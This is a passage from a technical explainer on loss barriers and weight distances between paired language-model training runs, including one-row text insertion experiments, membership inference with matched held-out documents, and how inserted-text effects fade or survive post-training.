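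The larger batches and lower learning rates that restored connectivity also left ResNets and VGG networks with a higher training loss at the end of training. Networks that learned less may have stayed closer to their common starting point, so some of the improvement in connectivity could have come from incomplete training rather than lower noise.

### Random and systematic differences in data

The noise interpretation works better for random differences than for systematic ones. If runs A and B have the same weights, the gradients on their next batches differ by

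(G_A − G_B) + (n_A − n_B)

G is the average gradient over all of a run's data, and the noise n is the deviation of one batch's gradient from that average. Larger batches shrink n and leave G unchanged. In the formula for g, n falls to zero when a batch contains the whole training set, but two runs with different training sets would still have different gradients.

For random halves of CIFAR-10, if we treat the images as independent samples, the first part is typically √(32/25,000), or about 4%, of the size of the second part at any one step. But it points the same way at every step, while the batch noise tends to cancel. If the weights stayed fixed, the two parts would contribute about equally after 780 steps, or one pass through 25,000 images.

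A systematic difference in the training data makes the first part much larger. Hepburn and colleagues trained one copy on 80% classes 0 to 4 and 20% classes 5 to 9, and the other on the reverse. They used training settings that had kept networks connected when each copy trained on a balanced half of the data. These settings also kept ResNets connected when the copies trained on their balanced halves with different SGD noise. With unbalanced classes, the ResNets and the deeper VGG networks developed barriers, while an 11-layer VGG and the simpler networks without convolutional layers remained stable. So, at least for ResNets, a persistent difference in data content can separate two runs under conditions in which random noise doesn't.

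Replacing one document is a much smaller change than any of these. If every example's gradient varies around the average to a similar degree, replacing one example in a batch of B changes the batch gradient by about 1/√B as much as drawing a new batch. For 256 rows of text, that is one sixteenth. The runs in a fork experiment also draw different batches at every later step, whereas the document is replaced only once. A network that is stable to SGD noise should therefore easily tolerate the replacement of one typical document.

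The estimate fails for a document with an unusually large gradient. It also becomes less reliable when someone inserts many related documents, because their gradients may all push the weights in a similar direction, as the unbalanced classes did.

### When the barrier on test data is misleading

Hepburn and colleagues also show that mixing networks can reduce accuracy even when the loss on test data stays flat. When they trained networks with three hidden layers on the two halves of CIFAR-10, they found no barrier in test loss, but the mixtures were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. They attribute this to *overfitting*, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

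A barrier that is clear on training images may not show up in the test loss. In one experiment, networks of the same kind were trained from different initializations. Along the line between their weights, accuracy on the training images fell by about 80%, but the loss on the test images only flattened out. The original networks already had a high test loss because of overfitting, and averaging their weights probably removed some of it, which offset the damage from leaving the basin.

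Large differences between the runs' data can lead to the same mismatch. Hepburn and colleagues trained VGG-like networks on satellite images, giving each copy a different wavelength of light. They chose a low learning rate and large batches to favour connectivity, and the barriers in test loss were small or close to zero. The mixtures still lost up to 15 percentage points of average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks the correct labels. Precision fell more when the two wavelengths were further apart, and less when each copy saw three wavelengths and the two sets overlapped.

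Overfitting is less of a concern for language models that train on most of their pretraining text only once. Fine-tuning may pass over a small dataset several times, so it makes sense to report accuracy alongside the loss barrier and to measure the barrier on training data as well.

### Fine-tuned models that end in different basins

Because stability increases during training, a fully pretrained image classifier is generally a safe starting point for a pair. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 75,000 steps and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from a late checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% of the initialization scale left no measurable barrier. With the datasets swapped, the barrier was still no more than about 0.01 nats. When they started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, fine-tuning was much less stable and resembled training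 from scratch.

Language models do not reliably follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues report that Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that training noise alone could lead fine-tuned language models to different basins. Such models start from the same pretrained weights, so extensive shared training does not guarantee that copies end up in the same basin.

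Kwok and colleagues then varied the amount of pretraining. They took checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps from the MultiBERTs, a set of retrained BERT models from Sellam and colleagues. From each checkpoint they fine-tuned pairs of copies on five language tasks, with one perturbation per pair and identical batches. Perturbing earlier in fine-tuning consistently gave larger barriers, as it had in image classifiers, but more pretraining did not consistently give smaller ones. The model with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (whether one text follows from another).

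They suggest that the longest-trained model may have fitted its pretraining data too closely and become brittle. They point to its lower accuracy on the two tasks before any fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence because both tasks have two possible answers and none of the models did much better than guessing. In order of increasing pretraining, the three checkpoints started with accuracies of 54%, 52% and 44% on QNLI, and 53%, 53% and 47% on RTE. Despite being less stable, the longest-trained model was the most accurate of the three on both tasks after fine-tuning, with 91% on QNLI and 66% on RTE.

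Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, on grade-school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. In this larger and more modern model, later checkpoints again tended to give higher barriers. The experiment used three checkpoints of one model and one fine-tuning task, with each measurement averaged over only two runs, so it does not show how general the trend is.

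The effect may not be specific to language. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned four *vision transformers*, image classifiers with an architecture similar to language models. One had received an extra round of training on ImageNet, and its barriers were about ten times as high as those of a same-sized model without the extra training. The comparison is suggestive, but the details of the extra training, including its learning-rate schedule, are unknown.

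All of these experiments switched the model to a new task. Continuing pretraining on similar text is a smaller change, so the fine-tuning results do not show whether longer pretraining would also make such paired runs less stable. They are still reason enough to measure the barrier rather than assume that a well-trained checkpoint keeps both runs in one basin.

### Distance and barrier after the onset

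Measuring the distance between the weights takes less computation than measuring a barrier, but it is an unreliable substitute. In Frankle and colleagues' fork experiments with full-sized networks, the distance between finished copies declined smoothly as the fork moved later, with no visible change at the step where the barrier disappeared. Some of Hepburn and colleagues' simple networks were linearly connected even though their weight vectors were almost at right angles.

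The relationship between distance and barrier also varies between pretrained models. For fine-tuned BERT models, distance had almost no correlation with the barrier on QNLI or on a grammatical acceptability task, and the correlation was weak or absent in the vision transformers. OLMo-1B was an exception among the language models. Its barriers rose more clearly with distance, much as they did in Kwok and colleagues' small image classifiers. For BERT, the similarity of internal activations, measured by angular CKA, was a better guide to the barrier than distance. Pairs with less similar activations had higher barriers on both tasks for which Kwok and colleagues report the comparison.

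## One replaced row of text early in pretraining

Fork experiments change the data order, and perturbation experiments change the weights directly. In an August 2026 preprint, Speck and Shepard instead replaced training text. They trained 32 small language models from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with four runs for each of eight seeds. The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and have 124 million weights.

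At step 200 of 9,536, three of the four runs at each seed received a new row of text in place of one of the 256 rows in the batch. The fourth run, the twin, kept the original row. Each run read about 2.4 million rows in total, and the three changed runs each differed from their twin in one of them.

The four runs at each seed had identical weights at step 199, and none of the 32 runs stopped and restarted. If the arithmetic had not been repeatable, the weights would almost certainly have differed by then, since Chang and colleagues' copies already differed after one step. So the arithmetic was probably repeatable after the insertion too, in which case the replaced row caused every later difference within a pair.

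### The inserted passages

Each new row had a different 194-token passage within the same surrounding text. One passage is a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for the Beatles' drummer on part of their 1964 world tour. Another describes Gizmo Harrington, a fictional session pianist for the band. The third is random keyboard characters.

Speck and Shepard matched the two prose passages, to within 0.14%, by how much each changed the gradient of the full batch. Without this match, a difference in the size of the change could have explained any later difference between the models. The two changes could still differ in direction, and Speck and Shepard did not include the random characters in the match.

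The main question was whether it matters if the rest of the corpus also mentions a passage's subject. The training text contains the name "Jimmie Nicol" four times, three of them in one article, and never contains "Gizmo Harrington". Before training the 32 models, Speck and Shepard registered a single test, which fixed the comparison in advance. For each seed they would compute

B(invented, twin) − B(true, twin)

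where B is the loss barrier between the finished models, and then test whether the average over the eight seeds differs from zero. They originally described this as a test of false against true text. They adopted the description in terms of corpus mentions after they knew the result, but left the test itself unchanged.

The contrast between the two subjects is weaker than it sounds, because a run has processed only 2.1% of its training text by step 200. If the order is random, there is about a 2% chance that the article about Nicol has appeared by then, so for most seeds the model had probably not been trained on either name before the insertion.

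### The effect on the passage itself

Speck and Shepard measured how much the models had learned from a passage by its gain, which is how much lower the passage's loss was after training on it than after training on the other prose passage.

By step 249, about fifty steps after the insertion, there was a clear gain on both passages at all eight seeds (p < 0.0001). A gain of 0.04 nats means that the probability of each correct token rose by about 4% on average, after a single exposure. At the end of training, neither gain was statistically significant:

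| Passage | Gain at step 249 (nats per token) | p-value at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented (Harrington) | 0.039 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| True (Nicol) | 0.044 | 0.71 | 0.079 |

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that, with a given design, has a stated probability (here 80%) of producing a significant result. It depends on how much the measurements vary between seeds, and the final measurements for the Nicol passage varied about three times as much as those for the Harrington passage.

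The evidence for fading is therefore much stronger for the Harrington passage than for the Nicol passage. If the Harrington gain had stayed at 0.039 nats, the final test would have detected it about 99% of the time. If the Nicol gain had stayed at 0.044 nats, the test would have detected it only about one time in three, so the failure to detect it is weak evidence that it faded. Even for Harrington, if the gain had only halved, the test would have missed it about 40% of the time.

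Another complication for the Nicol result is that every run at a seed also trains on the article about Nicol at some point. The article contains his surname 25 times and mentions his bankruptcy, which is also in the inserted passage. A model that never received the passage could learn some of the same facts from the article, which would shrink the gain even if the model that received the passage had forgotten nothing.

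Speck and Shepard did not register these passage measurements in advance, but added them after seeing that the barrier and other general measures did not distinguish the passages.

### A difference on a passage the model never saw

The passage test would have given a different answer if Speck and Shepard had compared each model with its twin. They tested nine differences at the end of training. The largest, 0.0522 nats, was between models with an insertion and their twins, on a passage that none of these models had trained on. It had the same sign at all eight seeds, and its p-value was 0.013 after correction for the nine tests.

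This difference is larger than either gain at step 249. Someone who measured only the model that *had* trained on a passage, against its twin, could easily have mistaken a difference like this for lasting memory of the text.

Comparing the two prose models with each other avoids this mistake only to the extent that both insertions cause the same drift. The gradient matching makes that more plausible but does not guarantee it.

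The consistent sign needs an explanation, because we would expect a randomly amplified disturbance to raise the loss at some seeds and lower it at others. The surrounding text is one possible cause. About 830 of the 1,024 tokens in each new row are the same in every insertion, and no twin received them at step 200. The models may have learned something from those tokens that affects all the passages. Repeating the experiment with different surrounding text would test this.

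### Fast growth that could not last

Speck and Shepard kept five checkpoints from each run. For the models with the Harrington passage, the average Euclidean distance from the twin was:

| Step | Distance from the twin | Average growth per step since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0 | |
| 249 | 1.38 | |
| 299 | 8.72 | 3.8% |
| 5,049 | 219.7 | 0.07% |
| 9,535 | 236.9 | 0.002% |

Between steps 249 and 299, the distance grew by a factor of 6.3. If it had kept growing at that rate, doubling about every 19 steps, it would have reached 220 by about step 387 and about 10⁷⁷ by step 5,049. Even linear growth at the average speed between steps 249 and 299, 0.147 per step, would have brought the distance to about 700 by step 5,049, more than three times the measured value.

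Growth must therefore have slowed sharply at some point after step 299, but the timing is unknown because there is no checkpoint between steps 299 and 5,049. Two early checkpoints are also too few to establish that growth was exponential at first. They fit equally well with a distance proportional to the number of steps since the insertion raised to the power 2.6.

Speck and Shepard logged the loss on each training batch at every step, which gives a finer record. At step 200, the average difference in loss between a Harrington model and its twin was 0.00079 nats. The weights were still identical at that point, so the difference came entirely from the replaced row. The loss on that row differed from the loss on the original row by about 256 times as much, or 0.2 nats.

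From the next step on, both runs read the same batches, so any difference in loss came from their weights. The difference was 0.00007 nats at step 210, 0.0006 at step 220 and 0.0108 at step 280, about 160 times its value at step 210. It grew by an average of about 25% per step over the first ten steps and 5% per step over the next sixty. This looks more like a short burst than growth at a constant rate.

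Speck and Shepard describe the low value at step 210 as an unexplained dip in the disturbance. Most of the dip appears because the value at step 200 measures a difference in text, while the later values measure a difference in weights. The rest is a small fall from 0.00010 at step 205 to 0.00007 at step 210. Speck and Shepard had no checkpoints from those steps, so they could not test whether the weights also moved closer together.

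Between step 300 and the end of training, the distance from the twin grew 27-fold, while the difference in batch loss fell to 0.0014 nats. The two models may still make different predictions despite the small difference in average loss, as models did in Liu and colleagues' pretraining experiment, where the effect persisted up to 2,000 steps after the perturbation.

The falling learning rate may explain why the distance levelled off in the second half. The rate was about half its peak by step 5,049 and a tenth of its peak by the end. As a rough check, suppose the two runs drift apart like a random walk, with step sizes proportional to the learning rate. Squared distances then add up, so about 10% of the final squared distance should come from the steps after 5,049. The measured share is 14%, so explaining the levelling-off doesn't require a special stabilizing process.

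### Prose and random characters moved the weights equally far

The content of the row made almost no difference to how far the models ended up from their twins:

| Models compared | Pairs | Mean loss barrier (nats), with standard deviation | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented passage and twin | 8 | 0.153 ± 0.016 | 236.9 |
| True passage and twin | 8 | 0.146 ± 0.024 | 233.4 |
| Random characters and twin | 8 | 0.145 ± 0.025 | 234.8 |
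| Twins from different seeds | 28 | 4.930 ± 0.288 | 532.9 |

At every checkpoint after the insertion, the average distances for the three kinds of text were within 2% of each other. The random characters changed the batch loss at step 200 about one and a half times as much as the prose did, but they did not leave the models any farther from their twins. This agrees with the perturbation experiments, in which the size of the initial disturbance hardly affected the final distance.

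In the registered test, the barrier averaged 0.0068 nats higher for the invented passage than for the true one (p = 0.51, 95% confidence interval −0.016 to 0.030). The minimum detectable effect was 0.032 nats, about a fifth of the average barrier between a model and its twin. A large effect of the passage's subject is therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a small one. On held-out text, the two prose models differed by 0.00044 nats (p = 0.31), where the minimum detectable effect was 0.0013 nats.

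Across all 24 models with insertions, the distance averages 235.0, which is 44.1% of its seed floor, and the barrier averages 0.148 nats, which is 3.0% of its seed floor. If the weights of two seeds are unrelated and have equal norms, a distance ratio r corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − r² between a model's weights and its twin's, which is about 0.81 here.

The activations also stayed similar, with neuron-by-neuron cosine similarities of at least 0.82 between models and their twins. Replacing one row changed the weights substantially, but most neurons still responded much like their counterparts in the twin. The difference in activations did not indicate the row's content either. Centered kernel alignment with the twin differed between the two prose passages by at most 0.0011 at any of the thirteen layers, which was not significant.

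### Whether the model stayed in its basin

Speck and Shepard conclude that the insertion moved a model within its basin but not out of it. The comparison with other seeds supports this up to a point, since replacing one row clearly did much less than changing the seed. The highest of the 24 barriers between a model and its twin was 0.189 nats, while the lowest between two models with different seeds was 4.66 nats, about 25 times as high.

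The conclusion is less certain if a basin must have no barriers. Kwok and colleagues treat any nonzero barrier as a sign that two networks are in different convex basins.

These barriers are too high and too consistent to be measurement noise. The lowest of the 24 was 0.115 nats, and the barriers that Speck and Shepard rechecked with four times as much test text changed by about 1%. By the strict definition, therefore, a low ridge separates each model from its twin. Calling both sides one basin is reasonable only with a tolerance of at least 0.19 nats, and their only basis for such a tolerance was the comparison with seeds.

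That comparison depends on whether one first aligns the networks from different seeds. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes an alignment method for language models that reorders neurons and attention heads and rotates the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The method's last step adjusts the alignment to lower the loss of the mixtures directly.

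For two small GPT-2-style models trained independently, this reduced the barrier from 4.35 to 0.41 nats, whereas matching the weights alone reduced it only to 1.57. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends the approach by adjusting both networks at once. For independently trained Pythia models with 160 million weights, the barrier fell from 6.28 to 0.18 nats, whereas weight matching alone barely changed it.

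If alignment also reduced the barrier between Speck and Shepard's seeds to a tenth of its size, the barrier of 0.148 nats between a model and its twin would be 30% of the seed floor instead of 3%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has aligned these models. A fair comparison would also have to align each model with its twin, which might lower that barrier too.

Speck and Shepard call the roughly 15-fold ratio between the two percentages, 44.1% and 3.0%, a lower bound, but aligning the seeds could make it much smaller. They reason that alignment would shrink the distance between seeds and so raise the 44.1%. It would also shrink the barrier between seeds and so raise the 3.0%, probably by a larger factor. Kwok and colleagues note that weight matching generally does not reduce the distance much, while the learned methods have reduced barriers more than tenfold.

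Part of the gap also comes from comparing a length with a height. For a smooth loss, the barrier B between two models at distance d satisfies

B ≤ κ · d² / 8

where κ is the strongest downward curvature of the loss along the line between them. At a given curvature, halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter. We should thus expect barriers to fall faster than distances, and it is fairer to compare the 3.0% with the square of 44.1%, which is about 19%. The barrier is still lower than distance alone would suggest, but by a factor of about 6 instead of 15.

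The timing of the insertion also limits the conclusion. Speck and Shepard inserted the row at step 200, 2.1% of the way through training, when the warmup ended and the learning rate reached its peak. In Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers, which also warmed up for 2% of training, much of the extreme sensitivity had disappeared after 0.5% of training, which would be step 48 in Speck and Shepard's run. Speck and Shepard's models may already have passed their most sensitive period, so replacing a row in the first few steps might lead to a much higher barrier.

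Forking the run at step 200 into two copies that read all later batches in different orders would help to interpret the measured barrier of 0.148 nats. If the barrier between these copies were much higher, the network would still have been unstable to ordinary training noise at step 200, and the measured barrier would be low because replacing one row disturbs the network so little. A similar barrier would suggest that the network had largely settled by then.

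Even if the models shared a basin, they might not work alike. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, two networks with no loss barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

### One pair of passages

The experiment covers one model size, one corpus, one insertion step and one row position. A larger model might retain a passage longer, and a row that appears several times might have a lasting effect even though a single copy did not. Speck and Shepard list these limitations, and no independent group has yet repeated the experiment.

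The comparison between an attested and an invented subject uses only one pair of passages. The passages also differ in wording, rhythm and how common their names are, and only one is true. Running more seeds cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of corpus mentions. If the registered test had found a difference, it might not have applied to any other texts.

More seeds would also have been an inefficient way to improve that test. The reported standard deviations imply a correlation of only about 0.06 between the two barriers at the same seed, so pairing by seed removed almost none of the variation. Each run took 9.8 hours. Speck and Shepard conclude that they would use the same computing time for more pairs of passages, because an extra pair takes as much computing time as an extra seed and would show whether the result holds for other texts.

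## Thousands of documents inserted late in training

In an experiment reported in October 2026, Banaei and colleagues inserted 7,814 documents into one training run, whereas Speck and Shepard's models each received a single new row of text. Banaei's team wanted to know whether someone can tell from a finished model that a particular document was in its training data, a task called *membership inference*.

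The Allen Institute had trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens of text and then on another 50 billion in a stage called *mid-training*, during which the learning rate falls linearly from about 0.000074 to zero. Banaei and colleagues reran mid-training with the documents inserted. For the twin, they used the institute's own run, which had the same seed. The two runs therefore share all but about the last 1.2% of pretraining.

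Some documents were inserted more than once, for a total of 12,414 copies, or 0.135% of the stage's tokens. Every copy began at the start of a chunk, with no unrelated text in front of it. Ordinary documents often begin partway through a chunk, so their effects may be harder to detect. The inserted documents fall into thirteen groups that differ in source, number of copies or kind of text, so that one run could be used to study several questions. This design follows *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which combined many experiments in the same pretraining run.

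### Matched pairs and the coin flip

For each inserted document, Banaei and colleagues needed a similar one that they could just as well have inserted. They found it as follows:

1. Within each group, sort the candidate documents into four length classes.
2. Within each class, order them by how well the starting checkpoint predicts them.
3. Pair neighbouring documents.
4. Flip a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert. The other is its *held-out partner*, and neither run trains on it.

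They then measured how much each document gained from the treatment as a whole:

gain(d) = ℓ(d; model with insertions) − ℓ(d; twin)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per token, the negative of the loss. The estimated effect of inserting a document is the average difference in gain over all N pairs:

effect = (1/N) · Σ [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)]

Here is one pair with invented numbers:

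| Paper | Twin | Model with insertions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, inserted | −2.410 | −2.345 | 0.065 |
| B, held out | −2.450 | −2.408 | 0.042 |

Paper A was easier to predict from the start, and subtracting the twin's score removes this advantage. Paper B also gained 0.042 nats, although neither model trained on it, so a gain of that size can occur without training on the paper. The remaining 0.023 nats is this pair's estimate of the effect of inserting A.

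The estimate for a single pair may be wrong because A might have gained more than B even if B had been inserted instead. For instance, A could be closer in subject to the other inserted papers. But the coin was equally likely to choose B, so such advantages cancel on average over many pairs. The effects of the amplified disturbance also cancel on average, because it should not systematically favour the document the coin chose.

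The main results come from 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, and each inserted document was added once. To avoid documents the model had already trained on, Banaei and colleagues searched all its earlier training data for shared passages of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidates. Shorter or paraphrased overlaps may remain.

### A clear average, but weak evidence about one document

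Inserting a document once raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's rose (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), which makes each correct token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs.

To test whether chance could explain the average, Banaei and colleagues flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random, as the coin flips would have done if insertion had no effect. They repeated this 100,000 times and never got an average as large as the observed one.

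Deciding whether one particular document was in the training data is much harder. A common measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen inserted document scores higher than a randomly chosen held-out one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the gain as the score, the AUC was 0.767. This is lower than the 85.4% for matched pairs because a random inserted document and a random held-out document usually differ more than the members of a matched pair.

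Accusing a company of training on a particular document requires a low rate of false alarms. Suppose an investigator flags only documents whose gain exceeds that of 99% of the held-out ones. The investigator would wrongly flag about 48 of the 4,832 held-out documents and correctly flag 186 of the inserted ones, or 3.8%. If half of the suspected documents were in the training data, 79% of the flags would be correct. If only 0.2% were, more than 99% of the flags would be false alarms.

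The average effect is so clear because averaging removes most of the variation between pairs. The differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats, so the standard error of their average is 0.0309/√N:

| Pairs averaged | Standard error (nats per token) | Average effect divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0309 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 0.0086 | 2.6 |
| 4,832 | 0.0004 | 50 |

According to Banaei and colleagues, 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that someone trained a model on a collection. A claim about a collection can therefore be well supported even when claims about its individual documents are not.

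Scoring more text from the same document helps only up to a point. For arXiv papers with at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added only 0.003. At that length, most of the variation comes from real differences between papers in how much their gains changed, which extra tokens can't remove.

Inserted StackExchange posts were easier to identify than inserted arXiv papers, with an AUC of 0.962 compared with 0.718, though the average effects were nearly the same (0.0251 and 0.0232 nats). Gains varied less among held-out posts than among held-out papers, so the effect of inserting a post was easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each group, an investigator could find 52% of the inserted posts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 5.5% of the inserted papers.

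Adjusting the score for noise in each document's tokens raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8% with a single threshold, and to 31.4% with separate thresholds. Banaei and colleagues chose the adjusted score, the separate thresholds and the tests on collections after planning the experiment, so these results are exploratory.

For one group of papers, Banaei and colleagues inserted text from the LaTeX source files. When they scored text extracted from the PDFs of the same papers, the effect was about 35% as large, with a wide confidence interval of 10% to 53%. Much of the effect evidently depended on the exact notation and formatting of the text.

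The original comparison used LaTeX text for the inserted papers and PDF text for their partners. This was a mistake, because the twin, which had trained on neither set of papers, scored the two formats so differently that its scores alone could separate them with an AUC of 0.84. Scoring the matched documents with the twin is therefore a useful test of whether the matching worked.

### How much the same-seed twin adds

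The Allen Institute also released a mid-training run with the same data in a different order. Banaei and colleagues repeated the analysis with this run in place of the twin, then with the starting checkpoint, and finally with no comparison model:

| Comparison model | AUC | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with the same seed | 0.767 | 13 |
| Run with another seed | 0.745 | 14 |
| Starting checkpoint | 0.603 | 87 |
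| None | 0.519 | |

With the other seed, the average effect was again 0.0221 nats. To see why, write a document's gain over the other-seed run as

gain′(d) = gain(d) + [ℓ(d; twin) − ℓ(d; other seed)]

The term in brackets compares two models that trained on neither member of the pair. The coin flip could not affect this term, so its expected value is the same for inserted and held-out documents and cancels in the pair difference. Any comparison model that had not trained on the documents would give the right average effect in the long run, but a closer model makes the estimate more precise.

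The run with another seed was nearly as good as the twin because the two had separated so late. They started mid-training from the same weights, after 4 trillion shared tokens, and the learning rate was already low and falling. On text that nobody had inserted, the difference between the two seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 nats per document. Each pair contains two documents, so seed noise amounts to about

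2 · 0.0075² / 0.0309² = 12%

of the variance of the pair differences. Exact pairing can remove no more than that. In experiments that start from scratch, different seeds also mean different initial weights, and a run with another seed may be a much worse substitute.

This result applies to the average log-likelihood of a document. Banaei and colleagues did not measure loss barriers between the seeds or compare their weights and activations, so a researcher comparing the insides of two models might still benefit from a twin with the same seed. Their second-seed model was also trained on the institute's exact mix of data, which an outsider might not be able to reproduce.

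The comparison between seeds also provides some evidence about the differences in hardware and software between the run with the insertions and its twin. If these had made the two runs as unlike as two seeds, the twin would have been no better for comparison than the other seed. With independent seed noise added, the standard deviation of the pair differences should rise from 0.0309 to

√(0.0309² + 2 · 0.0075²) = 0.0327

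and the average effect should fall from 0.71 to 0.68 standard deviations. Banaei and colleagues measured 0.68, which suggests that the pairing survived the change of hardware reasonably well.

But the experiment cannot rule out that the hardware and software also shifted the log-likelihood of many documents in the same direction. Such a shift would mostly cancel within pairs. In support of this, the average difference between the documents due for insertion and their partners was still within 0.0011 nats of zero at the last checkpoint before each insertion. The shift would not cancel in the gains of held-out documents, which are the evidence for spillover.

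### Spillover to documents that neither run contained

The held-out partners gained 0.0243 nats on average, slightly more than the effect of insertion itself. The size of this spillover depended strongly on the type of text:

| Type of text | Inserted tokens (millions) | Average gain of documents never inserted (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 60.8 | 0.0421 |
| Edited Wikipedia pages | 4.0 | 0.0044 |
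| Other Wikipedia pages | 1.6 | 0.0107 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.8 | 0.0066 |

For arXiv papers, the spillover was almost twice the effect of inserting a paper once. A separate set of arXiv papers that were never candidates for insertion gained 0.0440 nats, so the result does not depend on how the pairs were chosen.

Ninety percent of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, and arXiv papers gained the most. This suggests a general shift towards scientific text, since an amplified disturbance or a change of hardware would not obviously favour one source. The other sources do not follow this pattern. The edited Wikipedia pages received more tokens than the other Wikipedia pages but gained less, possibly because the model had already trained on their originals and had less to learn. Banaei and colleagues therefore do not claim that spillover rises steadily with the amount of inserted text.

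Without the partners, someone comparing the model with its twin would have attributed both effects, a total of 0.0464 nats, to insertion. That is about twice the correct value. For arXiv papers, the estimate would have been almost three times the correct value.

Comparing different types of text can cause even worse errors. Inserted StackExchange posts gained about 0.032 nats on average, less than arXiv papers that neither model had trained on. When Banaei and colleagues compared collections of 13 held-out arXiv papers with held-out StackExchange posts, their test misidentified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Larger collections would not solve this problem, because the spillover shifts the average.

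The partners remove only the average spillover. The gains of individual held-out documents had a standard deviation of 0.0286 nats, nearly four times that of the difference between seeds. This uneven spillover is probably a major reason why single documents are so hard to identify. It also means the results apply to documents inserted together with thousands of others. A run with only one inserted document would have less spillover, which might make that document easier to detect.

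### Why early and late insertions look alike at the end

An inserted document's effect on the finished model hardly depended on when it was inserted. Over the first 90% of mid-training, inserting a document 1,000 updates later raised its final effect by only 0.0004 nats. Readers could easily take this to mean that the model forgets almost nothing.

The checkpoints show that it forgets a great deal. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 updates apart. The difference between an inserted document and its partner stayed near zero until the insertion, jumped, and then faded:

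| Time of insertion | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

A document that appears early changes the weights more because the learning rate is higher, but the longer training that follows also reduces its effect more. With this schedule, the two influences almost exactly cancel by the end. They cannot be separated using the final model alone, because every later document is both more recent and learned at a lower rate.

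Averaged over all insertion times, 68% of the peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true losses are probably larger, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 updates later on average, and some of the effect had already faded by then.

Both models trained on the same text after each insertion, apart from the other insertions, so the fading doesn't come from the twin catching up. The results also fit the GPT-2 experiment, in which a single early exposure left no detectable gain at the end of training.

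### Repeated copies

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy | Found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.020 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.020 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.020 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.021 | |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.023 | |

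After 32 copies, the probability of each correct token had roughly doubled relative to the partner run's. The curve c · rᵏ, where r is the number of copies, fitted best with k = 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04). Later copies showed no sign of having less effect, although the effect would have to level off eventually because a log-likelihood cannot rise above zero.

Repeating a document makes it easier to identify because its effect grows faster than the variation between pairs. From one copy to eight, the effect became about seven times as large, while the standard deviation of the pair differences only about doubled. Most papers became identifiable between four and eight copies. The detection rates are rough because each level from two to 16 copies had only about 100 pairs, and the threshold depended on one or two held-out papers.

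Placing the copies close together made little difference. Four copies within 1% of the run produced an effect of 0.0757 nats, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread over the whole stage.

### Survival through post-training

Companies usually train a language model further before releasing it as an assistant. Banaei and colleagues applied the Allen Institute's full recipe for this training to the model with the insertions and to its twin, using the same data, order and seeds for both. The recipe consists of training on examples of good answers, training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

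| Stage | Effect (nats per token) | AUC | Correlation with pair differences after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | |
| After example answers | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 0.59 |
| After comparisons | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 0.34 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 0.32 |

The average effect fell at first but recovered to 89% of its original size by the end. The effects on individual documents were much less stable. If post-training had only added random variation to the original pair differences, increasing their standard deviation from 0.0309 to 0.0355, their correlation with the original values would have been about 0.87. The measured correlation was 0.32, so post-training must have erased or reversed many of the original differences between documents.

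Someone studying a pair of released assistants can thus expect to find an average effect of the inserted data, but the documents with the strongest effects may not be the same ones as in the base model.

### Text inserted throughout pretraining

The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues add evidence from a larger model and from insertions made throughout pretraining. Each of the eight core models has one or eight billion weights and was trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without insertions.

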